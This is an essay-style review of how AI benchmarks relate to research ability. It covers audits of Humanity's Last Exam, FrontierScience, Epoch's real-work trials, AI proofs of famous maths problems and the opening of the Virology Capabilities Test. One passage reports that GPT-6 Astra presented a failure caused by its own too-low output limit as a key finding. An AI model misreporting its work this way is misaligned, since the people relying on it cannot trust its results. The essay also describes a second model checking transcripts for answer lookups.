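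The organisers have a fair point about single reviewers. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that settled the matter, and the others had missed it. The organisers also argue, less convincingly, that some answers come from contributors' hands-on experience, which outsiders can't easily find in the literature. Such an answer may well be right, but the organisers' own rules required unambiguous answers that experts in the field accept. If competent experts can't tell whether an answer is right, the question is a poor test of expertise even when the answer key is correct.

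*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest audit, covers the whole exam and checks each question, answer and worked solution separately. Outside experts assessed them, several leading models attempted each question eight times, and a team at the Chinese company Alibaba made the final decisions. The team accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 undecided.

These figures make the exam look worse than it is. The 668 accepted questions are only 27% of the total, but the audit's 19 kinds of defect include redundant steps in a worked solution, which don't affect a model's score. Zhai and colleagues also tried to repair questions only in mathematics, the natural sciences, medicine and computing, where experts can settle what is correct. In other fields they were more cautious and classed doubtful questions as undecided. Models have since scored above 60% on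 the original exam, which would be nearly impossible if only 27% of its answer keys were usable.

We can make a better estimate from the scores that Zhai and colleagues report for seven models, before and after the repairs, on questions without images. GPT-5.2's score rose by 38 points, from 14.4% to 52.5%, on questions whose wording or answer they had changed, and by about 10 points, from 33.4% to 43.3%, on the full set. If all the improvement came from the changed questions, those must make up 9.95/38.04, or about 26%, of the full set. The same calculation gives between 24% and 29% for the other six models. So about a quarter of the questions had a fault in the wording or answer that Zhai and colleagues thought worth correcting, though some of these were only faults of notation.

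Others were plain mistakes. One question concerned speculative decoding, in which a fast "draft" model proposes words and a second model accepts or rejects them. It asked how often the second model would accept a proposal if the two models were identical. The official answer was less than 100% of the time, because different calculations on a graphics chip produce slightly different rounding errors. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to 100%, which is what the theory implies. An engineer might have defended the original answer, but the question was about the theory.

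Their results also fit the selection effect. From the same figures, GPT-5.2 scored about 40% on the unchanged questions, compared with 52% on the changed ones after repair. Apparently, many of the faulty questions were not very hard and had passed the filter because they were faulty. But the audit also used models' answers as part of its evidence, so some corrections may have moved the answer key towards whatever models tend to say. Both effects would raise the scores, and the published totals don't show how much each contributed.

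The repairs raised the scores, but no model overtook another. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Alibaba also develops the Qwen models, two of which were in the test. Zhai and colleagues give before-and-after scores for one of them, which gained 8 points, about the same as its competitors. The errors therefore make all models look less able than they are, but distort comparisons between them less.

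Wrong answer keys also make models look more overconfident. In the organisers' tests, each model had to state how sure it was of its answer. GPT-4o had a calibration error of 89%, so its stated confidence was far out of line with its accuracy. GPT-5's error was 50%, which was better but still poor. In *HLE-Verified*, GPT-5.2's calibration error on the changed questions fell from 63 to 28 after the repairs, because on some of them it had been confident and right while the key was wrong. Its error on the full set was still 36, so bad keys explain only part of the problem.

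### From 2.7% to above 60%

In the table below, the scores up to GPT-5 come from the organisers. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* gives the leading score in February 2026. The figures for Claude Mythos Preview come from *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of that model's test results. The last row comes from Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*.

| Date of test or model | Model | Score |
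|---|---|---|
| Launch | GPT-4o | 2.7% |
| Launch | o1 | 8.0% |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 48.4% |
| 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, without tools | 56.8% |
| 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, with tools | 64.7% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.4% |

The launch scores were low partly by design. Writers had to submit questions that GPT-4o, o1 and other models got wrong, so those models could score above zero mainly because a model's answers vary between attempts. The questions were also hard for DeepSeek R1, which was not used to filter them and scored only 8.5% on those without images. The organisers warn against reading much into small changes near zero, but scores have since risen far too much for that warning to apply.

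Some of the rise could have other causes. Developers have had access to the public questions since early 2025, so the answers may be in their models' training data. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) also made its grading more robust on several tests, including this one, and its overall scores rose slightly. Neither cause seems likely to account for most of a 50-point gain, especially as the same models were improving on many other tests.

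Claude Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher with tools that let it search the web, open pages and run code. Since the exam's answers are online, the testers blocked sources known to discuss it. Another Claude model then read the transcripts for signs that Mythos had found an answer on such a site, and the testers marked confirmed cases as wrong. The score with tools is closer to how a scientist or an attacker would use a model, while the score without them is better for comparing what models know and can work out unaided.

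Humanity's Last Exam is approaching its ceiling but is not yet saturated. The organisers' disagreement rate suggests that the answer key is unusable on 15.4% of the questions, which would put the ceiling at about 85%. If the key is unusable on all of the roughly 26% that Zhai and colleagues corrected, the ceiling is about 74%, though this is probably too low because models got some of those questions right before the corrections. Claude Opus 5.5's score of 61.4% is still about 13 points below the lower estimate, whereas the best GPQA scores are already within the range of estimates for GPQA's ceiling.

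Live Science reports that human experts score around 90% in their own fields. That is hard to reconcile with the organisers' audits, since someone who disagrees with the answer key on 15% of the questions can't score much above 85%. The best models remain well short of a perfect score, but how far they are from a human expert is less certain.

Testers have begun to replace the exam. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, half on knowledge and half on reasoning. The company's *AI Model Evaluations* now lists the original under "Legacy". HLE-Diamond counts for 10% of the company's overall index, and a new set of 70 scientific research tasks that models carry out on a computer counts for 15%.

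## Scientific research tasks: what models do when there is no answer key

Researchers rarely know the right answer in advance, so testers can't grade a model's research against an answer key. They can instead write a checklist of what a good solution should contain, run the experiment the model proposes, or show the model's work to people who do the same job. OpenAI has tried a checklist and a laboratory experiment. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has graded models on its own staff's work.

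### FrontierScience, an exam in two halves

In December 2025, OpenAI released FrontierScience, a set of over 700 questions in physics, chemistry and biology. OpenAI has published 160 of them. A hundred of these are short problems in the style of the international science olympiads, which are contests for school students. The other 60 are tasks of the kind that come up in research. Former olympiad medallists and national coaches wrote the short problems, and 45 working scientists wrote the research tasks (Wang, Lin and colleagues, *FrontierScience*, 2026).

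An olympiad problem has a single short answer. In one problem, two masses orbit each other, and the model must find a point beyond the heavier one where a third mass could orbit at the same rate. The answer is a formula, so the marker only has to check whether the model's formula is equivalent.

A research task should take a scientist at least three to five hours. One is about phthalocyanines, a family of ring-shaped dyes. The model must explain how changing certain nitrogen atoms in the ring affects the dye's properties, and how chemists make the altered rings. The scientist who wrote the task also wrote a ten-point rubric listing what a good answer should contain. For example, correctly describing the reaction that builds the ring earns one point. An answer succeeds if it earns at least seven points. GPT-5 marks the answers, and Wang and colleagues found that its marks did not differ meaningfully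 from those of human markers.

The rubric is still a kind of answer key, because the scientist has decided in advance what a good answer contains. A model gets no credit for a sound idea that the scientist didn't think of. But the model has to build a long argument without answer options, and it can earn partial credit for correct steps.

The models did much worse on the research half. The table gives the scores at launch. Gemini 3 Pro's research score comes from AI CERTs, and the rest come from Dataconomy.

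| Model | Olympiad half | Research half |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 77.1% | 25.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.1% | 12.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4% | 17.5% |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were one point apart on the olympiad problems, but GPT-5.2 succeeded about twice as often on the research tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 came third on the olympiad problems and second on the research tasks. With only 60 research tasks, the standard error of GPT-5.2's score could be as large as 5.6 points, so the five-point difference between Claude and Gemini may be chance. The drop of more than 50 points from the olympiad problems to the research tasks is too large to be chance.

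That drop is also hard to interpret because the research score is the share of attempts that earned at least seven points, which doesn't show how close the failures came. In an invented example, a model's marks average 5.65 with a standard deviation of 2, and about 25% of its attempts reach seven. If the average rises by one point, about 43% do. A small improvement in the answers can therefore produce a large jump in the score.

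The scores were also low partly because OpenAI tried draft tasks on its own unreleased models and rejected or rewrote those on which the models did well. This filter probably made the test harder for OpenAI's models than for its competitors'. Nobody has measured how well scientists do on these tasks, so the 25% can't be compared with a human score. Many scientists might fail a three-hour task outside their speciality.

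These results are also a year old, and models have improved quickly on other research-style tests, so FrontierScience's 25% can't be taken as the current limit of what AI can do in research. In Terminal-Bench-Science, models carry out scientific research tasks on a computer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, scored 52.6%, compared with 24.7% for its predecessor, Fable 5, according to R&D World. The standard errors were about four points, so the test still separates the best models easily, which GPQA no longer does.

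### GPT-5 and a better way to join DNA

GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 tied on the research half of FrontierScience, each failing about three-quarters of the time. In the same month, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had improved a real laboratory method.

Biologists routinely join pieces of DNA by Gibson assembly, a method invented in 2009. Enzymes expose matching strands at the ends of the pieces, the strands pair up, and other enzymes seal the joins, all in one tube at one temperature. The biologists then put the joined DNA into bacteria. Each bacterium that takes it up can grow into a visible colony, so researchers count the colonies to measure how well the procedure worked.

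OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an experiment with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. The task was to insert a harmless gene for a fluorescent green protein into a standard loop of DNA. In each of five rounds, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten variants of the reaction that joins the gene to the loop. Scientists ran them, counted the bacterial colonies and gave GPT-5 the best results before the next round. GPT-5 also proposed 13 ways of getting the DNA into the bacteria, in a single round.

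Two of its ideas held up. One was to add two proteins, gp32 and RecA, to the joining reaction. The first keeps the loose ends of DNA from tangling, and the second helps each end pair with its match. Adding them produced 2.6 times as many correct colonies as the standard reaction. The other was to concentrate the bacteria before adding the DNA, which produced 36 times as many. Together, the two changes gave a 79-fold improvement.

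OpenAI's announcement credits the 79-fold gain to "a novel mechanism", but the new mechanism, a pair of proteins, gave only a 2.6-fold improvement. Another additive already improves this type of reaction about 2.5-fold. Most of the gain came from concentrating the bacteria, and other researchers had already reported a similar technique at an earlier stage of the procedure. OpenAI has a good case that the protein idea was original. As far as it knows, nobody had used these two proteins together in a laboratory method. Either protein alone made the reaction worse, so someone testing them one at a time would probably have given up on both.

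People did more of the work than OpenAI's description of the experiment suggests. They chose the problem, the starting method and the measure of success before the rounds began, and they checked the results afterwards. OpenAI's statement that the only human intervention was to carry out the procedures and upload the data is true only of the rounds themselves. The later checks mattered because each variant had been measured only once, so the top results were partly due to luck. If all 44 joining reactions had been equally good, the luckiest would still have looked about 2.2 standard deviations better than average. When OpenAI's team retested the top eight, many did less well than before. The final figures come from three independent repeats of the best candidates.

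How far the result generalises is uncertain. OpenAI tested the new reaction on one pair of DNA pieces and does not expect it to replace the standard reaction for most purposes, because the standard one is simpler and more robust. It also chose a problem that suited the model, with few ingredients, an obvious measure of success and results within a day or two. Research on ageing in mice has none of these advantages. OpenAI reports no comparison with scientists, weaker models or a simple search program given the same 44 attempts, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement required GPT-5.

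The partners also tested one early variant with a robot that followed plain-English instructions in place of the scientists. The relative improvement was nearly the same (2.13-fold with the robot against 2.39-fold with the scientists), but the robot produced only about a tenth as many colonies, so the scientists' skill made a large difference even in a routine procedure. The experiment can't show what people without such skills would achieve with a model's help, but a later trial tested this directly with novices.

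OpenAI has since moved on to designing proteins. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*, reports that 35 of 322 proteins designed with GPT-6.2 attached to their targets in laboratory tests. Whether 11% is a good success rate depends on how hard the targets were and how often other methods succeed. But laboratory tests can show whether a model has designed a working protein, which exam questions cannot.

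### Six models try to do Epoch's work

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work, covering graphic design, short research reports, data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model got about the same background information as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

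Epoch graded the results by the standards it uses for its employees. A model's score is the share of requirements its work met, and 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand over the task. In October the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, call that "still a failed task", because a manager would have rejected or revised all of that work if an employee had submitted it. They also warn that 65% doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, since they may have met the easier requirements first.

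Epoch's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, found that none of the six newer models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's combined index of benchmark scores. The best result was in data-centre research, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

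One reason for the gap may be that an index hides differences between subjects. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee split the index by subject for the previous generation of models. GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall and set a record in mathematics, but was three points behind in software engineering. Good office work may also need abilities that few benchmarks cover. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted. This is one writer's judgement, but it fits Epoch's results. A model with this weakness could still do very well in exams, where the question states exactly what the examiner wants.

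### What an examiner does for the model

Someone who writes an exam question has already done part of a researcher's job by finding a problem that is worth solving and has a solution, collecting the relevant facts and leaving out the misleading ones. The faults Epoch found are mostly in this kind of work, which a model doesn't have to do when it answers an exam question.

*Choosing the problem.* In Epoch's research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas. They could suggest promising directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could carry out. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a separate Epoch test, measured originality more directly by asking models to invent an AI training technique that would work as well as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of that technique's improvement, even though the models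 could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. Owen and Bye had already chosen the goal, so the models only had to find a way to reach it.

Hong found that the models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. A scientist usually discards several drafts of an experiment or a paper, and has to recognise a bad one without being told. In an exam, someone else judges the answer, so a model that gets it right first time can score well even if it is bad at judging its own work. The Gibson assembly experiment gives less evidence about whether models can recognise a poor first attempt, because OpenAI's fixed instructions kept GPT-5 looking for new ideas, which limited its chances to refine the ones it had.

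*Telling a discovery from a mistake.* In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set too low a limit on how much text they could produce, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra reported this as a key finding about what the models could do, although its own limit had caused it. An exam question can cover a known mistake of this sort, but a candidate can tell from the question that something has gone wrong.

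The models in the November round also had trouble picking out the key findings from their results. A data set may support dozens of true statements, and the researcher has to decide which of them would change what readers think. In a multiple-choice question, the examiner has already chosen four statements to consider, and the candidate only has to identify the true one.

These skills matter more in some fields than in others. In mathematics, where AI systems have solved famous open problems, a computer can check a formal proof and reject a bad attempt at once. Experiments take longer to show whether an idea is right, and their results are less certain.

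A model can also be weak in all four skills and still be very useful, because the scientist who uses it can supply them. Epoch's test allowed no human help, so it measures how well models can replace a researcher. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, describes a pilot study of people working with models. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave everyone eight hours to make the same AI training program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. No group worked without AI, so the study measures the benefit of a newer model over an older one. The benefit compared with no AI could be larger.

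Working scientists already use models in this way. Biologists now report using language models almost as often as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in another issue of *The Epoch Brief*). They use language models for reading the literature, writing and coding, among other tasks. In all of these, a biologist can choose the problem and throw away a bad draft.

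### Whether research tests are any better

A defender of question sets could object that these research tests have problems at least as serious as GPQA's. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and anyone can check the marking. Epoch's October test had 11 tasks, all from one employer, and depended on its graders' opinions.

Whether the 17-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra could be chance depends on how much the difference between them varies from task to task. Suppose the November round also had 11 tasks. If the standard deviation of the difference were 20 points, the standard error of the average difference would be 20/√11, or about 6 points, and the gap would be almost three times that. If the standard deviation were 35 points, the standard error would be 10.6 points, and the gap could easily be chance.

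Epoch's choice of tasks also favours the conclusion that models fail. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. This is sensible for a test meant to show what models still can't do, but if Epoch removes every task that models learn to do, they will always fail the rest. The result "No model met the standard on any task" therefore applies only to the tasks Epoch kept, and Epoch's work as a whole is somewhat easier to automate than this result suggests.

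Even so, a noisy test of the right thing can predict better than a precise test of something else. The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between models and not chance. If *ρ* is the correlation between the ability a test measures and the outcome people care about, and *k* is the test's reliability, the correlation between the scores and the outcome is

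r = ρ√k.

In an invented example, a question set has a reliability of 0.95 but measures an ability that correlates at only 0.4 with research success, so its scores correlate at 0.39 with that success. A set of realistic tasks with a reliability of just 0.5, measuring an ability that correlates at 0.8, predicts success better, with a correlation of 0.57. It would remain the better predictor until its reliability fell below about 0.24. Among the leading models, a saturated question set would predict success even less well, because its reliability there is much lower than 0.95.

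The defender could correctly reply that nobody knows the value of *ρ* for Epoch's tasks or for FrontierScience. Nobody has shown that models with higher scores on either go on to produce more or better research. The argument for them is that their tasks are more like actual research. The same argument favours hazard perception tests over written driving tests, though in that case crash statistics support it.

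The results from the different methods partly agree. Epoch's graders relied on their own judgement, whereas Owen and Bye measured how much a training technique improved performance, which depends little on taste. Both found that models working alone were weak at original research. In the Gibson assembly experiment, by contrast, GPT-5 produced an original idea that worked, but people had framed the problem and did the checking. The evidence supports using models as research assistants much more strongly than letting them run a project, and a GPQA score of 95% doesn't show which of the two a model can do.

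### What Epoch would give up

Better tests of research ability are becoming more urgent. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's end-of-2026 update that models' abilities in AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

In May 2026 Epoch AI proposed that new benchmarks give up at least one feature of the old design: text-only questions, short tasks, easy marking, or tasks that human experts do better than models. It accepts that such tests will take more time and money.

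A test that goes beyond text can be easy to set up. Epoch's staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then gave models the instruction manual and asked them which step first used each part. The best model scored around 40%, while people seemed able to do the task in well under half an hour.

Longer tasks could include playing a series of card games, in which a player should improve with each game, or building a large program such as a compiler, which turns code into instructions for a computer. Length alone may not keep a test difficult as models improve. Earlier models scored below 40% on one test of keeping track of a large amount of text, but Claude Mythos scored 80%.

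Epoch suggests judging work that is hard to mark the way people already judge each other's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' solutions. A model could also submit a paper to a law review or compete for the best-paper award at a scientific conference.

Tests can also go beyond what any human can do. Epoch has collected math problems that people have tried and failed to solve, but whose solutions a computer can check. Other tests can measure how much a model speeds up a program or improves another model's training. These tasks have no known maximum score, so they remain useful after models reach human level.

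Epoch would still keep some reasoning questions. When a model fails at a long practical task, a narrower test can help show whether bad reasoning caused the failure.

The four changes would test different parts of a researcher's job. Longer tasks give a model time to notice and fix a poor first attempt. Unsolved problems have no answer key, but the organisers still choose the problems. Of Epoch's suggestions, the best-paper award comes closest to testing the whole job, because the entrant has to choose the question and decide which results to report. It would also be among the slowest and least consistent tests to mark, since reviewers take months and often disagree.

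## Mathematics: where exam skill and research came together

Mathematics provides the best argument against dismissing question scores. In 2025, AI models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 their successors settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. But GPQA scores hardly moved over the same period, and the best public models were still failing Epoch's office tasks.

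### Navier–Stokes, with and without an outside force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether the equations allowed a fluid that starts out smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. No real fluid can do that, so at that point the equations would have stopped describing real fluids. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars.

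OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a proof that the breakdown can happen. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth outside force acts on it. A vortex forms, spirals inward and grows long and thin, moving ever faster while its energy stays finite. The hard part was making the infinite speed come from the fluid's own motion rather than from an infinite outside force. Several terms in the equations grow without limit, but they cancel so precisely that the outside force stays smooth.

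About 10,000 AI agents, all running on an unreleased model, found the proof within 88 hours of the project's start. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, while OpenAI says it acted on a rumour and saw none of their work before they released it.

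On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result, also with a Lean version, showing that the breakdown can happen with no outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) describes their method, which made heavy use of AI, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. They first computed an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at different scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Tao calls this one of the routes experts had expected to work.

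### Seventeen million lines of proof

On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude and published it only as Lean code. The code is 17 million lines long, which is probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

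The volunteers who maintain Lean's library of mathematics, Mathlib, certified the proof a day later. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks. Experts vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, and several independent proof checkers accepted it.

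People still can't follow the whole argument. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that his own machine checks found no errors. He has begun writing a readable account with AI's help, but his 265-page draft rests on thirteen assumptions it doesn't prove outright.

### FrontierMath and its faulty answers

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of original mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The answers are usually large whole numbers or complicated expressions, so guessing scores about zero.

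Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reported that the best single run on FrontierMath had scored 29% by October 2025. By September 2026 models had reached 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, had predicted 32% by the end of the year.

Some of that rise came from repairs to the test. Mathematicians had reviewed every problem before release, and second reviews of a sample had suggested that about one problem in 20 needed correcting. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes most of those flags as valid. In June, Epoch released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, according to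 the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

These errors change what the 2025 results mean. That October, Epoch pooled all its runs and found that models had solved 57% of the problems at least once. It estimated that further attempts with the same models would level off below 70%. But if a third of the problems had fatal errors, a perfect mathematician could have scored only about 67%, and the models had already solved about 85% of the solvable problems. Errors in the benchmark therefore explain much of the apparent limit on the models. By the same rough calculation, the best single run scored about 43% on the sound problems, so even without the repairs, scores would have more than doubled within a year.

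OpenAI has an advantage on this test. It commissioned 300 of the problems and can see the questions and solutions for all but 50 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. A high score from an OpenAI model is therefore more convincing if the model does equally well on those 50.

Epoch AI has collected unsolved problems in a separate set, FrontierMath: Open Problems. A model that solves one has made a discovery, and Epoch expects each problem to be more useful as a case study than as part of a percentage score.

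### Why the step from answering to discovering was short

An exam needs an answer key, but Lean can check a proof of a theorem that nobody has proved before, as long as people have stated it correctly. This removes one of the biggest differences between an exam and research. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes proof strategies and Lean checks each step. The system solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

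The work is also all text and needs no laboratory, so thousands of agents can work at once and failures cost little. The programmer Simon Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens (small pieces of text) OpenAI's agents wrote during the project, on all the problems they tried, would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. Navier–Stokes accounted for 130 billion of those tokens, or $6.5 million, which is about $650 for each of the 10,000 agents. An agent that spent days on a hopeless idea therefore wasted a few hundred dollars.

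Cheap attempts are most useful when the checking is reliable. In an invented example, each attempt has a 1 in 2,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one of 10,000 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^10,000, or about 99.3%.

On average, five of about 10,000 attempts succeed. A perfect checker accepts only those five. A checker that wrongly passes 1% of the failures also accepts about 100 bad results, so fewer than one in twenty of the results it accepts is correct.

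Real attempts aren't independent, because copies of one model tend to try the same approaches. Epoch ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times. It solved 29% of the problems in a single run, and the share solved at least once rose to 39% after four runs, 45% after 16 and 46% after 32. Epoch then gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none of them. Extra attempts help much more if the agents try different approaches, and OpenAI's staff put much of their effort into getting them to do so.

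### What people and earlier mathematicians supplied

OpenAI's staff gave different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to different groups of agents. Some groups tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth, and others tried to prove that it can break down. The staff also set easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours.

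The staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the Millennium problems, so they moved agents to it from the others and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try a range of approaches, and used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the rest. Exam candidates don't have to decide which problem to abandon or how to divide work among 10,000 people.

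Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* traces the approach to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Alpöge and Buckmaster's September results on related equations also built on the pair's work, according to Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*.

Models need less direction for some kinds of work. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in eleven days. Anthropic reports that people occasionally commented on priorities or encouraged the agents, but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents divided up the work and checked one another's statements. But mathematicians had already proved the theorem, so the agents didn't have to discover whether it was true.

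The amount of human help behind new results varies widely. Quanta Magazine, as cited in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), contrasts the months Alpöge spent guiding Claude with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. An expert's direction seems to have mattered most on the hardest problem.

A correct proof may also be less useful than it seems. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) pointed out that solving the Navier–Stokes problem would not transform weather or climate modelling. Mathematicians valued the problem largely because solving it might produce new ideas, and Tao feared that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil it as a source of further advances. That outcome isn't inevitable, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports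 that human experts have unpacked an AI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis.

### How much warning the scores gave

In summer 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the results showed better reliability but no new ability. The five were fairly easy by olympiad standards, and both models failed the one problem that demanded creativity.

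AI's discoveries were small at that time. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the AI system AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known solutions to 23 of the 67 problems it was tested on. The first famous conjecture settled with AI was the Jacobian conjecture, which Alpöge disproved using Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports. That was about 12 months after the olympiad. Navier–Stokes followed about 14 months after the olympiad, and the Riemann hypothesis about 16 months after it.

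The lag was different for FrontierMath. Models scored 29% 11 months before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and reached 94% at about the same time as the proof, so anyone who waited for the test to saturate would have had almost no warning. The speed of the rise was more informative than any particular score.

Failures on open problems were also a poor guide to what AI would soon prove. In June 2026, *The million-dollar race to 'blow up' math's hardest equations* (Howlett, 2026) reported results that seemed to challenge AI's promise on fluid equations. OpenAI's proof came three months later. In August, an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but made progress on a related question, raising the share of cases known to obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2% (Anthropic, *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, 2026). The full proof came three months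 after that.

OpenAI staff decided to try their new model on the Millennium problems partly because it had done unusually well on benchmarks, including in mathematics. The rumour that someone had solved two of the problems also encouraged them.

Ordinary mathematicians were also finding AI useful. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that in August 2026, mathematicians acknowledged using AI in 25% of new preprints, up from 4% in April, and credited it with a substantial research contribution in 6%. The evidence linking scores to research is stronger here than any for GPQA, because the scores and the discoveries are in the same subject. But the fact that both rose over the same period doesn't show that a model with a higher score is better at mathematical research.

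### What a laboratory can't copy

Some scientific work has the same advantages as mathematics. A model can write code, run simulations and propose thousands of protein designs without any lab work, and a computer can quickly reject many of the bad designs. Scores on expert-question benchmarks are more likely to predict usefulness in this kind of work than in laboratory experiments.

Lean can confirm a proof, but no program can confirm that a new drug works. Lean rejects a particular line, whereas a biologist whose experiment fails may not know whether the idea was wrong or a sample was contaminated. Experiments can also produce false successes, as happened with some of GPT-5's DNA-joining reactions. A single experiment is therefore like the unreliable checker in the invented example. Scientists can catch false successes by repeating experiments, but each repeat takes time, materials and skilled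 work.

Running more agents won't speed up a slow experiment, such as a study of ageing. An attack would also depend on materials and practical work, so the 2026 proofs are weak evidence that a model could help someone carry one out.

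## The Virology Capabilities Test: questions about laboratory problems

When an experiment fails, a virologist will often go through the notebook with a colleague, show them a picture of the cells and ask what to try next. Little of this advice reaches textbooks, so ordinary exams rarely cover it. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the best attempt so far to turn such advice into questions that a computer can mark.

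SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent pandemics, published the test in April 2025 with the Center for AI Safety, one of the two groups behind Humanity's Last Exam. Virology is dual-use, meaning the same skills can help someone develop a vaccine or misuse a virus.

### 322 problems from working virologists

Sixty-eight virologists contributed more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work, according to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary from the week of the release, gives the number as 57. SecureBio required contributors to have at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and they averaged nearly six. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, with neither side knowing who the other was. People outside the field then tried the questions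 using web search, and SecureBio dropped the ones they could answer. Of the 322 questions left, 221 include an image.

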